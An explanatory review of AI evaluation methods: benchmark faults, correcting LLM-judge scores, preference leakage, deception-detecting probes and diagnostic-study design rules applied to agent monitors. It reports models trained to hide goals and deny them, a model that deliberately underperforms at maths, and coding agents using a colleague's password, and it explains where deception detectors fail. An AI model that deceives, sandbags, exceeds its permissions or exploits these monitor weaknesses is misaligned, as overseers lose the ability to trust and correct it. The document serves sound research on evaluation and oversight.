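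That figure measures something different from OpenAI's 30%, because it includes 247 tasks whose main fault was in the grading setup, such as a script that ran a project's entire test suite when only one part mattered. Excluding those and a miscellaneous category leaves 212 tasks (29%) with leaked solutions, contradictory or incomplete instructions, or weak tests. Although 29% is close to 30%, this is not strong confirmation, because the two teams used different definitions and may have been referring to different tasks.

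The weak tests are the best reason to check passes as well as failures. Dan and colleagues put 34 tasks in this category. In one, a model could pass with a cache function that never returned anything useful, because the tests covered only what happened when something went wrong. A model that passes such a task produces no failure to investigate, and its developer has little reason to complain. Reviewers also differ in how readily they notice these faults. OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while its agents did so in 4.1%.

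SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another repair of the same benchmark from 2026, took a narrower approach. Dan and colleagues, whose benchmark competes with it, say its makers edited 102 tasks drawn from public fault reports and outside audits, including OpenAI's. The makers tested the edits by having models attempt the tasks, while the V2 team had relied on engineers. The narrower repair takes less work and fixes faults that have already affected someone. But people who report a fault have often just seen a good solution fail, so the reports probably describe more tests that are too strict than too weak, and repairs based on them will tend to raise scores.

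The benchmark's makers handled leaked fixes differently, by blocking access to code-hosting sites for every task. After that, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 failures became passes. Faults that raise a model's score can therefore outnumber those that lower it, even in a benchmark known mainly for wrongly rejecting good solutions.

A full audit isn't always practical, but checking a random sample of the tasks that nobody has flagged or reported usually is. The 23 engineers who worked on V2 spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. At that rate, one engineer would need about 90 hours to review a random sample of 45 of the 445 tasks that OpenAI's filter passed. Each broken task in the sample would represent about ten of the 445, and the estimate for the whole benchmark would no longer assume that the filter had missed nothing.

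## Evaluating automated judges and deception detectors

Few evaluators can have an engineer spend two hours grading every task, so many use a language model as the judge. The judge makes errors, so its scores depend on those errors as well as on the model it grades. Evaluators can correct for this if they know how often the judge errs. But they usually estimate that rate by comparing the judge's grades with human labels, and if the judge influenced those labels, the correction will be wrong.

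### Correcting a judge's score

Count "correct" as the positive result. A judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is then the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the share of its answers that the judge accepts, *p*, is made up of the correct answers it recognises and the wrong ones it lets through:

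*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their running example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 60% of a model's answers are correct, this judge accepts 90% of the correct answers (54% of all answers) and 30% of the wrong ones (12% of all answers), so it reports an accuracy of 66%. The formula recovers the true figure: (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.60.

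The raw score can be too high or too low. The same judge would give 30% to a model that got everything wrong and 90% to one that got everything right, so it overestimates true accuracies below 75% and underestimates those above.

A judge can also agree with people most of the time and still give a badly wrong score. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, a language model graded GPT-4o's answers and agreed with human raters on 88.3% of them. Nearly all its errors were rejections of answers that the humans accepted (10.8% of all answers, compared with 0.9% for the reverse), so it accepted only 62.1% of the answers, while the humans accepted 72.0%.

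Correcting a score makes it less precise, because dividing by *J* magnifies every sampling error. Suppose people grade 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to find the error rates of the judge in the running example. Even if the judge then grades an unlimited number of answers, the 95% confidence interval around 60% extends about 8 points either side. If those people had instead graded 200 of the model's answers without using the judge, the interval would have extended about 7 points either side.

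Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85, and a judge just above that threshold helps only with models that are right about half the time. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better reply, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

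The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the answers being scored as on the answers people graded (the calibration set). In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The investigators applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs from two human reviewers, a kind absent from the calibration set. They call the assumption plausible but untested. An error in it could matter a lot when similar pairs are rare. If GPT-5.4 labelled 5% of the human pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 2.1%. But if its false alarm rate on human pairs were 1%, rather than the 3.2% found on the calibration pairs, the corrected figure should be 4.6%.

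### Calibration labels that follow the judge

Suppose the people who graded the calibration set had seen the judge's verdicts. The judge in the running example might then appear to have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. With these rates, the correction changes an observed 66% to (0.66 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80, or 64%. The raw score was six points too high, and the correction removes only about two of them.

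Graders who adopted the judge's verdict in half of their disagreements with it would produce rates close to these (0.95 and 0.84). If they always adopted it, both rates would be 1, and the correction would leave the 66% unchanged. The confidence interval would also be too narrow. With 200 calibration labels, it would shrink from about 8 points either side to about 5, because the judge would appear more accurate than it is.

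Even careful investigators can show human labellers the verdicts they are supposed to check. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) measured how often language models recommend films, toys or local businesses that don't exist in a given catalogue. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each recommendation with eight catalogue entries and picked the one that referred to the same item, if any did. Ravikumar tested the judge against 201 human judgements, but the labelling form showed the judge's verdict.

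To check whether seeing the verdicts had affected the labels, the annotator relabelled 59 items with the verdict hidden, and 94.9% of the labels stayed the same. However, half of the catalogue entries on the form had also changed, and all three disagreements involved those entries. With so few items, the check had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Ravikumar concludes that the two sets of labels agree closely, but doesn't claim that the verdicts had no influence.

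Ravikumar had already discarded an earlier round of labels with a worse fault. In that round, the annotator saw only the catalogue entries selected by the text-matching rule under test. When the rule missed the right entry, the annotator never saw it and couldn't mark the rule wrong. The rule's measured sensitivity was exactly 1.0 on the catalogue where it made the most mistakes.

Even with unbiased labels, the correction can fail if there are too few of them. For films, it gave three of the four recommenders a negative rate of invented titles, which Ravikumar attributes to having only three invented titles among the labelled films. The false-alarm estimate was fragile too, because the published error rates imply that it came from one wrongly rejected film out of about 40 real ones, or 2.5%. The raw rates for those three recommenders were between 0.6% and 2.0%, and the correction starts by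 subtracting the false-alarm rate, so that one mistake was enough to push all three below zero.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* found that 13 of 49 healthcare studies used no human experts to validate the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. In 27 of the studies, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family. The review warns that a judge and a model with similar training will have the same knowledge gaps, so high agreement between them may come from shared errors.

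Experts who work independently could reveal those errors, but they also disagree with each other. On HealthBench, a large medical benchmark, agreement scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between the judge and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the human label is correct, so on questions like these it can at best estimate what a particular group of doctors would have said.

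### One calibration set for several models

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model saves on expensive labels. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the new model has a different accuracy, provided that the judge is equally good at grading it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the judge's error rates differ between models.

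If two models, A and B, share the same *q*₀ and *q*₁, most of the formula cancels out when one corrected score is subtracted from the other:

θ(A) − θ(B) = (*p*(A) − *p*(B)) / *J*

For any judge that is better than chance but imperfect, *J* lies between 0 and 1. Applying the same correction to both models therefore widens the raw gap between them and can never reverse it. If the judge scores the worse model higher, the correction increases that model's lead.

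Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where the right answers are known. Gemma was more accurate by 0.048. Two judges graded both models:

| Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw scores | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Shared correction | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Separate corrections | −0.002 | −0.066 |
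| PPI++ | +0.149 | +0.137 |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers. For Mistral Large, *J* was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The shared correction gave about the value the cancelled formula predicts, which is −0.127 divided by 0.38, or −0.33. Its confidence interval ran from −0.493 to −0.194, so the wrong conclusion would have looked well supported. Separate corrections avoided this false confidence, but their intervals were more than 0.9 wide, too wide to be useful.

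PPI++, the last method in the table, starts from human grades of a sample of the model's own answers and adjusts them by part of the difference between the judge's scores on the full test and on that sample. The adjustment gets less weight when the judge is worse, so a useless judge does little harm. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also compared the two methods and, according to Fiedler, found PPI++ more efficient. In the biology comparison, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but made it about three times too large.

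Lee and colleagues warn against this family of methods because it fails when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the test. That is a good reason not to reuse an old calibration set, but a random sample of each model's own test answers would have the right share on average. Labelling such a sample would also show how well the judge grades that model, but every new model would need new labels.

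Fiedler recommends comparing *J* between models before sharing a calibration set, but says a small difference is necessary, not sufficient, to justify sharing. In a mathematics comparison, the models were practically tied and the difference in *J* was compatible with zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 0.089 with one judge and 0.057 with the other.

The check also can't detect a judge that is simply more lenient towards one model. Suppose the judge in the running example accepts 95% of model B's correct answers and 35% of its wrong ones, compared with 90% and 30% for model A. *J* is 0.6 for both. If both models are right 60% of the time, the raw scores are 66% for A and 71% for B, and the shared correction changes these to 60% and 68%. Evaluators would need to compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity across the models, and Fiedler also asks them to report both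 values.

### Preference leakage

A judge may be more lenient towards a model that learned from the judge's own writing. Developers often train a model on text that a larger model generated. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied cases where that larger model, or a related one, later grades the trained model. The trained model may have picked up habits of style and format that the judge prefers.

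GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a small model was trained on each set of responses, making it the student of the large model that wrote them. The three large models then judged the students two at a time. The preference leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If two students are evenly matched and each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

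| Judges (each also taught one of the students) | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row could mean that GPT-4o and Llama didn't favour their own students, or that they have similar preferences and favoured both students equally. The score can't distinguish between these cases because it only compares the judges with each other. In the second case, both judges would disadvantage a third student trained by a different teacher.

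Replacing the judge with a different model from the teacher's family reduced the effect but didn't always remove it. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were closely related to the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). The type of training also mattered. When the teachers only chose between pairs of responses and the students learned from those choices, the score was 5.2%.

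The judges didn't seem to recognise their students, doing about as well as guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the text did carry traces of the teacher. Having another model rewrite the responses in a different style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Rewriting looked less effective when GPT-4's judgements were compared with human labels. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of responses that people had already compared. One response in each pair came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 wrongly preferred that model 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other. Paraphrasing the responses did not reduce this gap, which was then 18.7 points, but an adjustment based on a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

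Public rankings provide limited evidence that automated judges favour models related to them. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on output from OpenAI's models, ranked on average 1.33 places higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when the ranking was based on human votes. However, three models from one family are too few to rule out other causes. Judges also do not always favour related models. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the Gemma judge underrated the Gemma model.

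Leakage complicates the correction because it makes a judge's error rates depend on who trained the model it is grading. Evaluators can't fix this by calibrating the judge on unrelated models, and developers often don't disclose which model generated their training data.

### Judges with a reference answer

Evaluators give many judges a reference answer and ask whether the model's answer matches it, instead of asking them to decide for themselves whether the answer is right. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a common version in which the judge compares the two answers twice, in different orders, and scores each comparison as no match, a partial match or an exact match. The model's score is the average of the two scores.

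When a judge is given the answer key, its accuracy reflects how well it compares texts, not whether it could find the mistake in an answer to a question that nobody has answered yet. If the judge will be used on a benchmark that always comes with a key, it should be tested with the key. But if a company wants the judge to check a model's work on new problems, the key is input leakage, and the judge should be tested without it.

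The human labels can depend on the same answer key as the judge. In *Beyond Case Law*, the raters had the official answer and the relevant legal documents, which allowed people without legal expertise to grade the answers. The two raters agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But if an official answer were wrong, both raters would probably mark the same correct answers as mistakes. A judge that followed the key would make the same error, so comparing its grades with the raters' would not reveal it.

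A judge that uses its own knowledge might catch an error in the answer key, but it might also overrule a key that is right. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) treats the judge's own knowledge as a source of failure and defines an ideal judge as one that grades by the reference it is given. That standard is sensible for a judge whose job is to apply a key, but a judge that meets it can't check the key, so evaluators have to audit the reference answers separately.

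### What a deception detector's label records

A deception detector judges whether a model is trying to mislead someone, which is a harder question than other automated judges usually address. Some detectors analyse the model's words. Others are probes, small classifiers applied to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Both kinds need examples labelled honest and deceptive, and the easiest way to get deceptive ones is to tell a model to lie.

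*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a widely used method, the instruction-pair probe. Experimenters present a factual statement to the model twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They cut the statement off before it becomes true or false, for example at "The blue whale is the". They then train the probe to predict from the model's activations which instruction preceded the statement.

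The reply is worded identically in both versions and contains no lie. This keeps the probe from learning merely which statements are false, in the hope that it learns the model's intention to deceive. But the label records only which instruction the model was given. A probe that detected only an instruction to lie would score perfectly on these examples, and on any test where models lie exactly when told to.

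*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how labels that coincide can mislead. In a simple game, a model learns a secret number, 0 or 1. It should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite when they ask for the number. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials to read the secret number from the model's activations. On those trials, the secret number always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the training data can't determine which of the two the probe has learned.

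On rival trials, the secret number and the answer the model was supposed to give are opposites. For a model that always lied to rivals, the probe's scores had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret number and 0.994 for the answer. The two figures must add up to 1, because reversing the labels reverses the ranking. The low figure therefore does not show that the model had hidden the truth from the probe. A probe trained on both kinds of trial, with the secret number as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000.

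The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement. The secret number was also written in the prompt, and the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. The experiment still shows that a truth probe can score far below chance even when the truth is easy to read from the activations.

### When an instructed lie isn't strategic deception

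Even a detector that ignored the instruction might not have learned to detect the kind of deception its developers care about. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They give three reasons for thinking that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

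A model's false answer may be a learned reflex, without being an attempt to deceive. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. To find out whether it is, an experimenter has to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes with what the other party believes.

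The model may also be playing a role. A scenario in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice before giving a false assurance. MASK counts the reply as dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

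Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, getting it to say otherwise was very hard, whereas in the MASK scenarios telling it to stop roleplaying almost always worked. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, then its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems:

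| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to produce | Someone still has to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is clear evidence | Deception without a stated plan counts as honest, and a detector may learn to spot only the stated plans |
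| Train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it | The experimenter chooses the belief | The training may produce a reflex, or fail to instil the belief |
| Study deception that arises in realistic tasks | A model's actions can reveal its beliefs | There are more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
| Train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception |

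Smith and colleagues accept that instructed and strategic lies may look alike inside a model, in which case a detector trained on instructed lies would also work on strategic ones. But they argue that nobody can test this yet, and that a company would need such evidence before it paused a deployment because a detector had flagged deception.

### Withholding the instruction

Several later studies were designed to keep the instruction from revealing the answer. In Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a probe judged whether four language models were lying about simple factual statements. A system prompt instructed the models either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt, and in some conditions it also received the model's activations.

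With the activations and all the training data, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.99 on this type of lie, but only 0.67 on types it had not been trained on. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the activations may still reflect the instruction to lie, even though the probe's input excludes the instruction's words. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC fell least in a game whose system prompts could also tell the model to lie. It fell most, to 0.49, when the model chose wrong answers for users who stated a harmful purpose. This pattern fits a probe that detects the after-effects of an instruction, although the new types of lie also differed from the original type in other ways.

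Another design gives the honest and dishonest examples the same instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes DolusChat, a dataset that pairs a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same system prompt and question. The system prompt can't predict the label, because it appears once with each. But it contains the relevant facts, which the truthful reply repeats and the dishonest one contradicts. A detector could do well by noticing the contradiction, which helps catch false statements but reveals little about intent.

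*Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes only on falsehoods about the context and tests them on falsehoods about the model itself. The probes transferred well and could classify the hidden goals of most of the models trained to have one. The exception was a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics, for which the AUROC was only 0.63.

### Verifying what the model believes

In *"Did you lie?"*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) addressed the problem of belief directly. They trained 13 models to behave in a hidden way and deny it when asked. Some, for example, assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept a response only if the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

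Because the models had also been trained on such reasoning, they might have learned to write about a belief without having it. Cooney and colleagues therefore gave some of them new tasks where the belief would matter but nobody mentioned it. One was to translate a first-person sentence into French, which requires masculine or feminine forms. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of such tasks with one version of the underlying model and 78% with the other. This is better evidence than a denial alone, but individual cases remain uncertain.

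They then compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models that a prompt had told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
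| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the collapse comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. The instruction-pair probe still ranked a lie above an honest reply about three times in four, but either very few lies crossed the threshold or honest replies must have crossed it almost as often. Training was not always the cause, either. When a prompt rather than training produced the same gender secret, the instruction-pair probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were already near chance, while the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85.

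A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. It read each conversation, including the model's reasoning but not the system prompt. However, that reasoning had also determined which responses counted as lies. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this favours a judge that reads the reasoning. It is close to incorporation bias, because the index test and the reference standard use the same evidence.

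They see no complete escape from this circularity. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie, so investigators can build test cases only from lies they can detect in some way. The best they can do is verify the belief through evidence the detector doesn't use. The translation task does this for a detector that reads only the denial.

These results also limit how useful the Rogan–Gladen correction would be to an auditor. *J* equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 on trained lies corresponds to a *J* of 0.04. An auditor who used that probe to estimate how often a model lies would have to divide by 0.04, so an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged replies would become an error of 25 points in the estimate.

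## Design rules from diagnostic studies, applied to AI evaluations

No formula could fix the lie detectors that failed on trained lies. The corrections that do work need data that a study must be designed to collect, such as a random sample of unflagged transcripts or labels from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. Medical researchers have compiled their design advice into standard checklists. People who evaluate AI systems can use most of this advice, though some rules are expensive to follow and a few are hard to apply at all.

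### Instruments for reporting and judging studies

STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) lists what investigators should report when they study the accuracy of a medical test. It dates from 2003, and the current version, STARD 2015, has 30 items. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains the reason for each item.

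Two of the items concern blinding. Investigators state whether the people reading the index test had the reference standard's results, and whether the people applying the reference standard had the index test's results. Cohen and colleagues stress that these items are meant only to inform the reader, not to imply that blinding is desirable or undesirable. A study that is open about what it did can therefore comply fully with STARD and still be badly biased.

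*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to AI, adding or modifying 18 items after consultation with more than 240 people. Investigators now also report who labelled the data and with what experience, whether the mix of cases matches the population the system is meant for, and whether anyone can audit the stored outputs. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the items on auditing outputs, sample size and access to the protocol are blank, so readers at least know what to ask about.

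Reviewers use *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) to judge how far they can trust other people's studies. It has six phases, in which reviewers state their question, define an "ideal test accuracy trial" for it, draw a flow diagram of each study, choose which accuracy estimates to assess, assess each one, and reach an overall judgement.

The ideal trial is new in this version. The University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, explains that the ideal trial helps reviewers focus their assessment of bias and decide whether a study applies to their question. For a monitor of coding agents, the ideal trial might run the monitor on every session from an ordinary month before any human has reacted. Experts who can't see the monitor's verdicts would then examine every session for as long as they need. No company would pay for that, but describing it shows where the real evaluation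 relied on shortcuts.

Reviewers also now judge each estimate separately instead of giving one grade to a whole study. A single grade wouldn't fit Kamran and colleagues' study of the first Epic sepsis model, for example, because input leakage is a serious problem for the AUROCs that include scores from after the first order but a much smaller problem for the AUROC that excludes them.

The previous version, QUADAS-2, had a "Flow and Timing" domain, which covered the delay between the two tests, whether every patient got a reference standard, whether they all got the same one, and whether the analysis included them all. QUADAS-3 replaces this domain with "Analysis", and replaces the reference standard domain with "Target Condition".

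QUADAS-2 had two questions about blinding, one for each direction, but none specifically about incorporation. The revision changed some of the questions, but reviewers using either version should consider incorporation separately, because it can occur even when blinding is perfect, as in the ambulance troponin study.

### How much design faults change the results

Researchers have tried to measure the effects of these faults by comparing studies of the same test that did and didn't have them. Lijmer and colleagues did this in 1999 for 218 test evaluations. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues did the same for 487 different studies in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006). Only one of those 487 met all the design standards they examined.

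Both teams summarised accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the number of true positives times true negatives, divided by the number of false positives times false negatives. For the elbow test, it is (521 × 581) / (617 × 17), or about 29. If studies with a fault have odds ratios 60% higher than studies without it, the relative odds ratio is 1.6. For a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, a relative odds ratio of 1.6 would raise both to only about 83.5%, and one of 4.9 would raise them to about 90%.

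| Design feature | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases compared with a separate control group | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |
| Different reference standards for different patients | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Reference standard for only some patients | No consistent effect | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |
| Index test is part of the reference standard | – | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
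| Incomplete blinding | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | No effect on average | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |
| Threshold chosen after seeing the data | – | 1.3 (0.8–1.9) |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | – | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The two teams defined some features differently. For example, the 1999 blinding figure is for reading the reference standard with knowledge of the index test, while the 2006 figure is for any study without blinding on both sides.

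The evidence is strongest for unrepresentative cases and differential verification, and thin for incorporation. Only 24 of the 487 studies had incorporation, and the interval runs from a 30% reduction in the odds ratio to nearly a tripling. An earlier review, *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (2004), found no evidence either way. Catalog of Bias's page on incorporation bias cites a 60% increase, but that figure is for differential verification. The main argument against incorporation is its mechanism, which is hard to dispute; these surveys add very little support.

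The odds ratio isn't affected by partial verification of this kind, so the weak result doesn't mean that partial verification is harmless. In the earlier example of a monitor that flagged 300 of 10,000 transcripts, the uncorrected odds ratio is (60 × 96) / (240 × 1), or 24. The corrected ratio is (60 × 9,600) / (240 × 100), which is also 24. Checking one unflagged transcript in a hundred shrinks the misses and the correct passes by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. Yet the correction lowers sensitivity from 98% to 37.5%. Rutjes and colleagues give this cancellation as a possible reason for their result, and Pavlou and colleagues suggest that it may explain why both surveys missed some biases.

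Newer evidence is largely inconclusive. Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues (2024), in *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, compared 308 studies of tests for blood clots and related disorders. Among laboratory tests, studies with doubtful patient selection reported a sensitivity 7.6 points lower and a specificity 16.3 points higher than the others. After adjustment for differences between the tests, none of the design effects on the odds ratio was statistically significant. The relative odds ratio for doubts about the reference standard was 1.22, with an interval from 0.62 to 2.41.

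These surveys compare different studies of different patients, so they can't cleanly isolate the effect of a fault. AI evaluators can, by grading the same outputs twice. Schroeder and colleagues did this with labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions and labels from people who hadn't. Their comparison is better evidence about assisted labels than medicine has about incorporation.

### Intended use and sampling

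An evaluator first decides what the system is for. Cohen and colleagues distinguish three uses of a diagnostic test. Doctors use a triage test before an existing test to decide who needs it, an add-on test after it, and a replacement test instead of it. A triage test used to rule out disease needs very high sensitivity, and false alarms are acceptable, while a test used to rule in disease needs high specificity. A monitor that sends suspicious sessions to a human is a triage test. If the same monitor automatically blocks an agent's actions, every false alarm stops legitimate work.

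Stating the use also determines what counts as input leakage, since a judgement that the system will always have is a fair input. Yang and colleagues start from the same point when they match evidence to claims. Stating the use costs almost nothing, but it limits what the developer can claim. A company that has tested its monitor for triage can't advertise the result as evidence that the monitor can work alone.

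To prevent spectrum bias, investigators enrol every eligible patient in order of arrival, or a random selection, instead of picking clear cases. The severity of the cases matters as much as the share of positives. Cohen and colleagues cite exercise tests for heart disease, which had a sensitivity of 39% in patients with one diseased artery, 58% with two and 77% with three. An investigator could get almost any of those figures by choosing the patients. Likewise, a monitor that catches an agent deleting a database may miss one that quietly widens its own permissions, so a test set of spectacular failures will overstate the monitor's sensitivity.

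In an AI evaluation, the rule means drawing transcripts from actual use. Serious misbehaviour is rare, so reviewers have to read many ordinary transcripts to find any. Outsiders often can't get these transcripts because developers keep them private. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found a partial substitute. They took 100 real sessions with coding agents from a public dataset, cut each one off partway through, and had an auditor (another language model playing the user) continue it towards a situation in which the agent might exceed its instructions.

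Lim and Neo spread their 100 sessions across software projects, because a random draw would have taken about 30 from a single project. They also excluded sessions already labelled as showing misbehaviour. Both choices make sense for comparing agents, but they mean that the results can't be read as rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use. In one scenario, an agent's own password fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's password in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model, but these figures don't measure how often agents come across such a file in practice.

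### Thresholds and blinding

Choosing a threshold after seeing the results makes a test look better than it is, especially in a small study. Suppose a test set contains ten bad transcripts, and the evaluator puts the threshold just below their lowest score. The measured sensitivity must then be 100%. A new bad transcript is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below all ten, and the expected sensitivity on new cases is 91%. With three bad transcripts, it would be 75%.

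For AI systems, the rule has to cover more than the threshold. An evaluator makes the same mistake by trying five prompts for a judge and reporting the best one, or by choosing the number of attempts after seeing the scores. *AUDIT-AI*, the protocol for a study of software that detects AI-written text, fixes thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% in advance and freezes the version of every detector. Fixing these choices in advance requires a separate set of cases for tuning, and sometimes the threshold turns out to be poorly chosen. The evaluator can still report what a better threshold would have achieved, if the report makes clear that it was chosen after seeing the results.

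Blinding prevents input leakage and review bias. In *AUDIT-AI*, two raters classify the geographic origin of each paper before the detectors score it, and a third settles disagreements. The detectors score the papers without information about their origin.

Lim and Neo blinded their automated judges to the auditor's written reasoning about how to steer the agent, because a judge that read it would know which misbehaviour to expect. The judges see the conversation only as the agent saw it. They can read the real part of the session for context but score only what the agent does after the cut, so faults in the original session don't count against the agent under test. Lim and Neo also verified the behavioural judges by hand.

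Blinding takes time. A monitor's explanation often identifies the suspicious line, and a reviewer who can't see it has to read the whole session. Someone also has to prepare the files so that filenames, the order of the cases and engineers' replies to alerts don't reveal the verdict.

### Checking every case and accounting for it

Giving every case the same reference standard prevents both kinds of verification bias. Cohen and colleagues report that up to 26% of diagnostic studies leave some patients unverified, most often because the reference standard is invasive. AI evaluators don't have that reason, since reading a transcript harms nobody. Their obstacle is the cost of expert time, which they can reduce by checking a random sample drawn with known probabilities and applying the correction for unchecked cases. Using a cheaper check for outputs that look fine would save money too, but it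 would bring back differential verification.

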